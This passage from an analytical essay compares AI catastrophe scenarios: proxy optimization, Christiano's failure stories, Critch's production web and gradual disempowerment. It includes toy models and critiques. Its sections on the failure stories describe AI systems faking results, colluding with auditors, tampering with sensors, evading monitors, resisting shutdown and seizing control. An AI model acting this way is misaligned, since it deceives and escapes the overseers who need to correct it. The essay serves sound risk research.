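The harm depends on how far the neglected good can fall. If a law required a minimum standard of care that kept *y* at 2 or above, the AI would have to stop at *x* = 8. Welfare would then stay at 16, which is below the best possible level but four times its starting level.

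### What happens to attributes that a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this pattern. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world continuously, pushing the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

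If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. This is why *y* ends at 0 in the clinic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state needn't be bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

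Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing a proxy is bad. For any level of utility *u*, however low, if the lower limit on at least one omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below, whatever algorithm the robot uses. This holds for every incomplete proxy if, and only if, the set of states that are feasible and have utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. The condition is met, for example, when each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, with the return shrinking towards zero, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use and that increasing any of them always takes more than a negligible amount of resources.

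The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy covers any other pair of the four attributes.

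The theorem makes an intuition exact, but it doesn't show how many real tasks fit its assumptions. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the assumption that everything strictly increases was "doing a lot of work", and that a casual reader might think more was happening than was. Another reviewer objected that no existing system had the general abilities the model assumes, which was a fairer complaint in 2020 than it is now.

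Neth (2026) makes a different criticism, that the model covers only proxies that leave something out completely. A proxy could respond to everything people care about and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism and gives a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic. In a separate model in the paper, developers deploy an agent once its values match human values in nearly all possible states of the world. If people regard no state as perfect, a set of values that differs from theirs in only one state can pass this check and still be catastrophic. For example, an agent that controls two railway switches could agree with people about three of the four settings and give its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. The result doesn't give the probability that training would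 produce such an agent.

Optimizing a proxy doesn't always end badly. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes earlier work on this law, in which the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large. Exam marks, for example, reflect ability plus error. If large errors are rare compared with great ability, the pupils with the very highest marks really are able. If large errors are common, many of those pupils just had large errors in their favour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases where maximizing the proxy also maximizes the goal from cases where it minimizes the goal.

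The system's ability also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that judge an AI by outcomes rather than actions. It gives conditions under which pursuing almost any such objective becomes catastrophic if the system is capable enough, because specifying a safe one would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. An agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid, for example, would need considerable skill even to get a harmful change accepted. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, much as the clinic would have done well to stop at (8, 2). Marklund and colleagues add that most known cases of systems exploiting flaws in their objectives were benign.

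Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, like the result of Marklund and colleagues, applies to an objective that never changes. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, they could guarantee steady improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the human's reactions. The human must also choose the attributes that matter most at each moment. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this requires knowing the true utility function, and a human who knew it could just give it to the robot. People in Christiano's stories keep correcting their proxies, but the world changes too fast for them and they know less and less about it.

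### What happens when people keep correcting the measure

In Part I, people cope for a while by noticing problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions case by case. Then the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by reasoning, so they leave the corrections to trial and error too. The correction process now pursues its own easily measured goal, and eventually the combined efforts of millions of AI systems work against any large repair. Many people sense that something is wrong, but their reform efforts are poorly directed. Experts can't agree on whether things are going badly, because people really are getting richer.

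*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes this process in much more detail. It begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, shipping, construction and investment, and people still understand what is happening. Soon engineers can't tell why one robot design is better than another, and investors can't assess a forecast that depends on future electricity prices. People start to judge the systems by results. They can see that companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, savings grow and American cities survive in simulated wars.

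Some of these results turn out to be fraudulent. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications to hide the loss. These frauds are easy to fix. Developers add a large penalty for any fraud discovered later, replace false accounts with corrected ones and check on the city by satellite. The systems learn that today's figures are only an indicator of their real goal, which includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year.

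People then build more checks on top of these. They audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others. When drones whose owners can't be traced start to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules and surveillance make it possible to hold someone responsible for every attack. These measures all work, and people are healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have, though hardly anyone understands the rules. People know the treaties between states work, at least roughly, because nobody is dying.

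By this stage, machines have built most of the sensors, the communications network and the systems that would reveal a private army. A person who visits a factory can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons except by asking another AI. Some automated auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Watchdogs once gave warnings that led to real changes, but now nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones, and people have grown numb to both.

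Finally, the systems that detect problems break down without any report showing it, and the violent takeover described earlier follows. The machines also insert vulnerabilities into sensors and replace the training data with endless perfect news. Christiano gave a reason to expect this in earlier work, which Carl Shulman quoted in a comment on the 2019 post. A system that needs its sensors to show good things can either make the world good or control what reaches the sensors, and the second option is much less constrained.

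The patches help explain why the ending is so severe. Each one removes a type of failure that people have detected, so the ones they can't detect remain. People in the story are so good at preventing visible disasters that the one that finally happens is invisible to them. Adding sensors doesn't solve this, because every new sensor and protection has to optimize something people can already measure. Real improvements come from people thinking ahead to new problems, which by the end is hopelessly slow compared with the automated world.

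A system that cared only about the data reaching its own copy, and not about how things look to people, would need to seize only its own hardware. Christiano expected failure to come somewhat earlier if each system were like this. He set the story in a world that goes from somewhat strange to completely transformed in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower change would make the story significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

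### How the two stories end

Christiano's 2019 story has no sharp break. It ends with human values as only one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one. Christiano left it unclear how bad life would be, so Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, set out four possibilities. People might slowly die out, as insects do in our world. They might be free of disease but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. They might be better off than today but have a say in only a small part of the future. Or they might live quite well because they had corrected the proxies along the way. Clarke thought Christiano had the third possibility in mind.

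In that version, people lose their ability to decide what happens next, but their lives don't get worse overall. The 2021 story instead leaves people "either dead or totally disempowered", and they never see the break that puts them in that position.

The 2019 and 2021 stories have more similar endings than they seem to. Christiano told Shulman that, if the only problem was specifying goals, he didn't expect robot armies in the short term. Developers could probably train systems to act in ways that produce videos people find acceptable, and the videos would still look fine after society had gone off course. But he conceded that Part I of the 2019 story was "misleading" about time, because the period it describes could be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later. In a later clarification, he counted catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI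 and called power-seeking the main way the problem becomes permanent. The 2019 story therefore covers the last period when people could still have changed course, and the 2021 story continues past it.

Shulman doubted that the period in between would last. He thought that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align more AI and to undo things like the manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

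### Would people notice and stop?

Critics of Part I have pointed out that people usually find the limits of a new tool before it does much damage. George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving optimization problems in the 1940s, once asked a computer to plan his diet. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could catch these errors because he read each plan before following it, whereas the systems in Part I act on their own and their mistakes are harder to spot. Clarke also takes the story to assume that AI runs a very large part of the economy, and that most people are, for the first time, not needed to keep it going.

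Another objection is that a gradual failure should have been visible by the late 2010s, when machine learning was already widely used. Defenders replied that AI still played only a small part in the economy, and they suggested biased classifiers and click-maximizing feeds as early signs. Clarke's example was crime-prediction software that is biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned this example because people might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias, and Clarke accepted the point.

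Other readers thought the story already described human institutions. A commenter called Zvi asked whether Part I was a prediction about AI or a description of current events. One example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide promotions. According to Clarke, who took the figures from a podcast, reported crime in New York was down by 80% in one year, while officers put the real fall at about 40%. The proxy overstated the improvement, but crime had still fallen substantially, and the people who manipulated the figures were eventually caught. Clarke suspected that tampering by AI systems would be harder to catch because they are hard to interpret.

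Machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data and its trouble with cause and effect, and one could write a disaster story about each. The usual reason for focusing on measurability is that developers will probably overcome the others, while getting a system to do what people mean instead of what they measure is the hardest to fix. When Tobias Baumann argued in the comments that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too, Christiano agreed that the weakness wasn't a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and he added that getting past it requires, in a real sense, "solving alignment". The disagreement is largely about whether developers will solve that problem in time. Shah somewhat expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve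 their own reasoning.

Even if people notice the problem, they may be unable to reverse it. Clarke gives five reasons, starting with competition between those who deploy the systems. Powerful people who profit from the systems will also lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019. It will also be unclear whether anything is wrong, because the measured evidence will all look good. These pressures would delay a response, and two others could make the loss permanent. People may depend on AI so heavily that they close the medical and law schools that would have trained human replacements. The systems may also resist correction, because switching them off would lower their scores. For example, even a limited police AI that aims to minimize the day's complaints could offer better protection to people who don't complain.

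Clarke found these mechanisms in three historical cases. Competition, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change, although the damage there is permanent because of physics. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their communities were larger and stronger, and after some generations they could no longer feed themselves any other way. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe gained from selling land to the British for guns and tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in war. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and later turned to confiscation and war.

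Shah thought New Zealand was a surprisingly good fit. But the settlers had their own aims and the backing of an empire, so they resemble a rival group seeking power more than software that lowers a complaint count. Clarke called the historical evidence "far from decisive" and suggested looking for cases in which the same mechanisms did not cause lock-in. Without such cases, nobody can say how often societies reverse this process once it has begun.

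## What does each story assume, and can both be true at once?

Clarke's list of reasons why people might fail to reverse a proxy failure starts with competition, which also drives the production web, so the two kinds of story share at least one assumption. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (SammyDMartin and Clarke, September 2021) compares the assumptions behind seven stories in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future.

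For each story, they considered which human decisions have to go wrong, how strong the incentives are to use AI despite the danger, how capable the AI systems must be to take over, and how "hackable" alignment is. *Hackability* is their term for how far case-by-case fixes, such as adding a sensor or adjusting a reward, are enough to keep AI systems behaving well. They assessed Christiano's two stories and the production web roughly as follows.

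| | Part I (2019) | Christiano's 2021 story | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure to keep using AI | Quite strong | Somewhat strong | Very strong |
| Pressure to fix small errors | Some | Significant | Almost none |
| Hackability | Intermediate | Lower than in Part I | Similar to the 2021 story |
| Capabilities needed for takeover | Almost none, because people hand over power | Hacking, and possibly control of drones or advanced nanotechnology | Somewhat less than in the 2021 story, because the systems needn't seize any sensors |
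| Outcome | People lose most of their control over the future but may survive | People are dead or have no power at all | People die out as machines use up resources |

SammyDMartin and Clarke warned that these readings of fictional stories could be wrong. They also drew conflicting conclusions about competitive pressure in the 2021 story. In one place they inferred that it must be weaker than in Part I, because people put so much effort into repairs. In another they thought it probably had to be somewhat stronger, or AI progress faster, to explain why people carry on after more frequent accidents. Both could be right, because repairs may be much less disruptive than stopping. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that paying for sensors and occasional expensive audits wasn't slowing people down much.

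The assumptions also trade off against each other. If competitive pressure is weak and people make sensible decisions, a disaster requires very capable AI or an alignment problem that is hard to fix. If pressure is strong, a disaster can happen with weaker systems and an easier alignment problem, because people put less effort into solving it. In the production web, for example, case-by-case fixes would work about as well as in Christiano's 2021 story, but firms hardly try them, so things go wrong sooner.

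### Why a slow story needs a reason to keep going

In the familiar story about a single overwhelming system, one bad decision to release it is enough for disaster, because nobody gets a second chance. Production-web and proxy-optimization stories mostly unfold over years, during which people use flawed systems, see some of them fail and have time to stop. These stories therefore need an explanation of why people don't stop.

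In Part I, few disasters are visible, so ordinary profit is reason enough to continue. In the 2021 story, people see frauds and accidents, but the fixes they make seem to work. In the production web, people can see that they are losing control, so the incentive to continue has to outweigh that knowledge.

Case-by-case fixes that work for a while may be more dangerous than fixes that never work. Repeated failures would probably persuade people to slow down, whereas fixes that work on weaker systems give people the confidence to hand over more decisions, until the systems become too capable for the fixes to work. SammyDMartin and Clarke thought in 2021 that the world was heading for this second case on outer alignment. The best workable method they knew of was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges, which is how the systems in Christiano's 2021 story learn.

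There are precedents for both restraint and carelessness. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from using nuclear weapons in some wars where these might have given a temporary advantage. But the world kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. AI would be like nuclear weapons only if people had already seen a smaller version of the disaster, the harm followed quickly, and everyone knew in advance that using the technology would be catastrophic. It would be more like fossil fuels if the profits came long before the damage and the damage fell mainly on other people.

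In both kinds of story the profits come first, but in the two numerical examples the damage falls on different people. The clinic's operator wants patients to do well, so showing the operator what was happening to *y* would give them a reason to change course. The owners of a firm at the reservoir bear little of the harm it causes, so they can know the full extent of that harm and still want to expand. The fossil-fuel precedent therefore fits the production web better than it fits a simple proxy failure.

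### What researchers thought in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports how likely researchers considered some of these stories. The online survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to divide the probability between five named scenarios and "other". On average they gave 18% to Part I, 16% to Part II and 16% to a single hostile superintelligence.

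The 18% is therefore conditional on a catastrophe and doesn't measure how likely one was. It also can't show whether researchers considered Part I more likely than the production web, which wasn't one of the options because Critch published it seven months after the survey. Anyone who already had something similar in mind would have had to choose "other", which had the highest median, at 20%.

The average also hides wide disagreement. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The figures are six years old, and I would use them only as a record of how unsettled expert opinion was.

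### Changing one condition at a time

A story depends on an assumption if the failure it describes would not happen without that assumption. The table shows total welfare when both numerical examples are rerun with no rivals, with perfect measurement, or with AIs that are all faithful to their operators. The units differ between the firms and the clinic, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

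| | Original result | No rivals | Perfect measurement | Faithful AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight firms, owners bear all the harm | −48 | 0 | −48 | −48 |
| Eight firms, half the harm falls on others | −48 | −48 | −48 | −48 |
| One clinic | 0 | 0 | 25 | Up to 25 |

A single owner of all eight firms holds back from expanding them if all the harm falls on the owner, but expands every one if half of it falls on other people. Removing competition therefore stops owners from ruining themselves but not from profiting from harm to other people. It would also remove what drives the production web, because a company with no rivals could keep people in charge without losing orders.

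The clinic never had rivals, so its story is the same without competition. Christiano's stories could also begin without competition, because a world government could train its AI systems on misleading measures. That government could stop more easily, since it wouldn't have to wait for a rival power to stop too, but it would still have to notice that something was wrong.

**Perfect measurement.** Suppose operators could see everything they care about, including the later effects of an AI's actions, and train the AI on that. The clinic's AI would then choose the best allocation, (5, 5). Neither of Christiano's stories would happen, because both depend on a gap between what looks good and what is good.

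The owners of the eight firms already have all the information they need, as do the regulators in version 1c of Critch's story. Perfect measurement could help firms keep an agreement, because each would see at once if another broke it. But the firms would first have to want an agreement, and those that profit from harm to others have no reason to want one.

**Faithful AIs.** An AI trying to do what the clinic's operator wanted would realize that the operator cares about patients and counts them only for convenience. Even if it couldn't measure care, it would know it was moving effort away from care and could tell the operator. It might still make mistakes, so welfare could end up below 25. Christiano's stories would be very different with AIs like this. He has said that every machine in his 2021 story is misaligned, and that the story isn't about helpful machines whose interactions go wrong.

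The firms at the reservoir have faithful AIs from the start, so this condition makes no difference to them. Whether a production web could lead to extinction with faithful AIs is more controversial. SammyDMartin and Clarke classed the production web's systems as misaligned because firms train them on something as crude as output.

They also invented a story, "Automated War", that comes closer to a disaster with faithful AIs. Countries hand their drones and weapons factories to AI systems that pursue their operators' goals well. But the systems coordinate poorly because they are bad at modelling one another and at predicting who would win a fight, so they start arms races and then wars they have committed themselves to in advance. To keep the wars going, SammyDMartin and Clarke had to add an alignment failure, in which the systems no longer stand down when told to.

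### When competition protects a bad measure

Both mechanisms can operate in the same market. Suppose the clinic gains a competitor, and both operators can now measure *y* as well as *x*. They know that 8 units of effort on patient numbers and 2 on care, or (8, 2), gives a welfare of 16, and that (10, 0) gives zero.

An insurer pays 100 a year for treatment in the town. It can see only how many patients each clinic treats, so it gives the whole contract to the clinic that treats more, or splits it equally if they tie. Each clinic then earns the following.

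| | Rival chooses (8, 2) | Rival chooses (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic chooses (8, 2) | 50 | 0 |
| Clinic chooses (10, 0) | 100 | 50 |

Whatever the rival does, a clinic earns 50 more by choosing (10, 0). Both therefore choose it and earn 50 each, the same as if both had stayed at (8, 2), but welfare at each clinic falls from 16 to zero. Neither operator has misjudged what is good for the patients. A clinic's AI could tell its operator that (8, 2) is better for patients, but it would also have to say that choosing (8, 2) will lose the contract.

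The same thing would happen if the money came from investors who fund whichever clinic is growing faster, or from customers who choose by patient numbers. So competition can keep a proxy error in place even after the people running the firms have recognized it. Here, Clarke's point that competition makes proxy failures harder to reverse means specifically that an operator who stops pursuing the proxy goes out of business, and its patients go to one who still pursues it.

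Better information would help only if it reached whoever pays, since the operators already have it. If the insurer could also see *y* and gave the contract to the clinic with the highest welfare, competition would move both clinics to (5, 5), to the patients' benefit. Patients who chose for themselves would probably do something similar, since they would notice if they got no care. The danger is greatest where buyers can't judge the product, as with the investment forecasts and robot designs in Christiano's 2021 story, or where the people harmed aren't the buyers.

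Merging the clinics would also remove the pressure. A single clinic whose operator knew about *y* could stay at (8, 2), or move to (5, 5), without losing the contract. So the failure in the two-clinic case requires both rivals and a payer who rewards the wrong thing.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, is the fullest account that uses both mechanisms. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. Voting and consumer choice help, but the dependence on human work and thought may matter more, and it's easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

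People lose this protection through the same kind of competition as in the production web. A version of the proxy mechanism then makes the problem worse, because economies, cultures and states already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Kulveit and his co-authors add that a civilization can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions. The example of the eight firms shows how this can happen.

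Their economic argument starts with the United States, where consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and payment for labour has stayed at about 60% for more than a century. Most people have money to buy things such as coffee because they work. If machines do the work, people lose their wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces. This could happen faster because people and firms have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to replace.

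An early rise in pay wouldn't show that workers were safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes an illustrative model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. After that, people might stay comfortable through welfare payments or shares but have less and less say in where resources go. In the worse case, they couldn't afford necessities.

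Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology survives only if people believe it and pass it on, so ideologies that destroyed their own communities tended to disappear. That safeguard weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

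States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them, and it means police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. The best real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. But these states still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison supports the claim that governments become less answerable as they depend less on people much better than it supports the extreme ending.

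*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that a healthy state would rescue a failing economy. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money to citizens, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Protecting people's incomes this way weakens their power over the state. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

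### Would the owners lose control too?

The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. It accepts that most people could lose their power this way, but objects that somebody would keep it. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in control.

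The economic part of the objection is that when wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from endless copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. This resembles the reservoir variant in which the owners profit at everyone else's expense. The result is terrible for most people, but humans are still in charge.

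*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's counterexample of English landowners, who were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost influence to entrepreneurs. Owning capital at the start of a period of rapid growth may therefore not be enough to stay in control. But the example counts only partly against the objection, because the landowners lost out to other people, and losing influence is much less severe than being unable to buy food.

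The critic also doubts that leaders would let themselves lose power. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If they had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers whether their current course would end in disaster. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier to sustain than in a single prisoner's dilemma. The critic guesses that every human losing power after developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The number is a personal impression, but I find the reasoning persuasive for a small group of leaders who can see the danger coming.

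Another reason for doubt is that the argument seems to need a middling level of alignment. If AI systems are only mildly misaligned, people could set millions of them to work on the remaining alignment problem, with years to make progress. But if the systems secretly sabotage that work, the story becomes the more familiar one about machines that seek power.

The same notes end with the critic's attempt to rescue the argument. It describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for customers. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and give them an edge over other people. They also adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, such as that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Some people still want truthful AI, but they control a shrinking share of resources. The critic found this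 version more convincing than expected. As with the two clinics, but on a much larger scale, firms gain by pleasing people and lose by investing in telling them the truth.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a more sympathetic review, argues that technical solutions to alignment are necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do once they work. A commenter replied that the problem would look much easier to solve if everyone had a faithful AI to represent their interests and look after their property. One of the paper's authors answered that even fully aligned personal representatives might not be enough. Another critic expected people to ask their AIs for advice and avoid any form of government that the AIs predicted would leave people powerless, though perhaps not when a problem requires coordination. The reservoir example does require it.

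The argument would be easier to test if it were more specific. In the original discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims like the one about rentier states. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the economic part easier to examine with a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from their jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The last step assumes that people without wages have no other income, which the critics dispute.

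### Would people resist?

The most recent follow-up comes from sociology and the history of technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, people watch their society slide towards disaster and hardly resist. He thinks this unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 with demands that included limits on AI.

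Resistance might also be stronger this time, since many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organize. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI. This break could happen before such AI exists.

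The historical cases are good evidence that people resist, but weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. *Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that later protests might be less effective than past ones, because a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early. This applies only once the government has such systems, so the period before then matters a great deal.

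Jedlička's other main objection is that countries will develop differently. The European Union has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. A single worldwide decline therefore seems less likely to him than different outcomes in different places. Such differences would help against a pure proxy failure, because countries using different measures would be less likely to make the same mistake, and people could compare the results. But the differences might not last under competition, because cautious countries could be forced to follow the others, as they are in version 1c of the production web.

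## Is the production web only a proxy failure repeated across many firms?

The eight firms at the reservoir harmed their owners even though each firm's AI served its owners perfectly. The harm is much greater in Critch's story, where the shareholders die along with everyone else. Several readers doubted that faithful AIs would let this happen, and debated it with Critch in 2021 in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. If they're right, the companies' AIs must have been pursuing something other than what their owners wanted, and the production web may just be Christiano's problem happening in many firms at once.

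### Why would a faithful AI let its owners starve?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thought that the disasters in Critch's stories happen because the management assistants aren't aligned with the people who own or use them. This is ordinary single-single misalignment, which would be a problem even with one company. She accepted that having many AI systems can cause problems of its own. Systems loyal to different users could end up in a tragedy of the commons, or an aligned system might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so its makers couldn't sacrifice any capability for safety. But she didn't think Critch's stories involved either problem.

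Christiano made the same objection in more detail. He agreed that competition makes companies produce a lot and reinvest most of what they earn. A company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders would do this too, and would also automate fully and trade with the rest of the web. But he didn't see why competition should decide what eventually happens to the proceeds.

For example, suppose two mining companies are equally efficient. The first has an AI that aims to mine as much as possible, and the second has one that aims to benefit the company's shareholders. Both AIs behave the same way until the shareholders need food. Then the second AI sells some ore and buys food or farmland, while the first keeps mining. Competition explains why both companies mine, but not why the second company's shareholders would starve.

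In Critch's story, the machines still get their factories and electricity while food and oxygen run out. Christiano would expect aligned AIs to put as much effort into securing what people need. He asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned chief executive would make as its company stops benefiting humanity.

Critch's post gives this objection some support. It describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that developers tuned to yield productive business practices. Christiano took this to mean that the firms are misaligned. Critch would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but accepted Christiano's term. The description also closely fits a proxy failure. Productive business practices stood in for what the owners wanted, and the software kept pursuing those practices after they stopped serving the owners.

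In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today. They generally aim to raise their share value, which can leave a shareholder worse off. A company might raise its share value by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by locking in and then exploiting customers who also own its shares. Someone with shares in two rival companies can lose money when one destroys the other.

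An AI acting in the poisoned shareholder's interests would stop the pollution, while one pursuing a higher share price would continue it. Drexler's examples therefore help show how shareholders could suffer, but the harm comes mostly from a bad proxy, which is Christiano's mechanism. The pollution case could also involve an externality, because shareholders who live far away would want the pollution to continue.

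Christiano also said that Critch's argument seems to apply to people trading with each other, who also have to produce a lot to keep up. Critch agreed, and thought that people were already on a slippery slope towards losing sight of their basic goals. He mentioned employees who feel used by the institutions they work for. Christiano replied that this shows an economy serving investors, managers and skilled workers better than everyone else. He considered this an important complaint, but a different one from companies failing their own shareholders.

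This distinction also limits Christiano's objection. Faithful AIs would protect company owners, but people without property could still lose everything, as in the version of the reservoir example where half of the harm falls on outsiders. The objection works against Critch's stories because everyone dies in them, including the owners, but it would be much weaker against a story in which the owners survived.

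### A board that stops checking

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive, or auto-CEO. At first, the board corrects the auto-CEO at regular check-ins, which keeps it closer to what the board wants. But check-ins are slow, and the board realizes they are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the auto-CEO to act without them more and more often. The auto-CEO may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

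Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one possible obstacle. He therefore answers Christiano that the auto-CEO doesn't discuss the coming disaster with the board because the board has told it not to take the time. Critch's board knows that it is accepting a less faithful system, unlike the people in Christiano's 2021 story, who trust their repairs.

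The example depends on treating alignment as a matter of degree. Critch thought it was unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1, because multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while doing the same with 1 still gives 1.

To see how this could apply to check-ins, suppose an auto-CEO makes 100 decisions a day. Each decision preserves 99.99% of the auto-CEO's agreement with the board, and each check-in restores that agreement to 100%.

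| Time between check-ins | Decisions made | Agreement just before the next check-in |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 | 99% |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 74% |
| One year | 36,500 | 3% |

The AI is the same in every row, but the company becomes almost useless to the board if the board checks only once a year. This result assumes that small errors accumulate. An AI that was trying to serve the board might instead notice that it was drifting and correct itself. Critch acknowledged that systems might converge on perfect alignment if they start close enough to it, but he doubted that many would start close enough.

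Christiano didn't accept that the auto-CEO was nearly aligned to begin with. He saw a "paradigm example" of misalignment in a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further and further from what the board really wants. He argued that if someone takes your property and you have to check on them every day to get it back, they aren't on your side. He thought the AIs in Critch's story could do something much better for their boards, and know this, but don't care. He expected the same behaviour if developers made no progress on alignment and put existing machine-learning systems in charge.

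Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. On this view, a system that needs check-ins is only slightly misaligned if a small team can do one in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if each takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system. The commenter guessed that Critch expected check-ins to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive anyway, while Christiano expected them to get much harder as AI became more capable.

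People might be able to live with slightly misaligned AI for a long time if check-ins stay easy, institutions keep watch, and competition doesn't become too intense. In Christiano's 2021 story, people try this and it works for a while before failing catastrophically.

### Why wouldn't the AIs make a deal?

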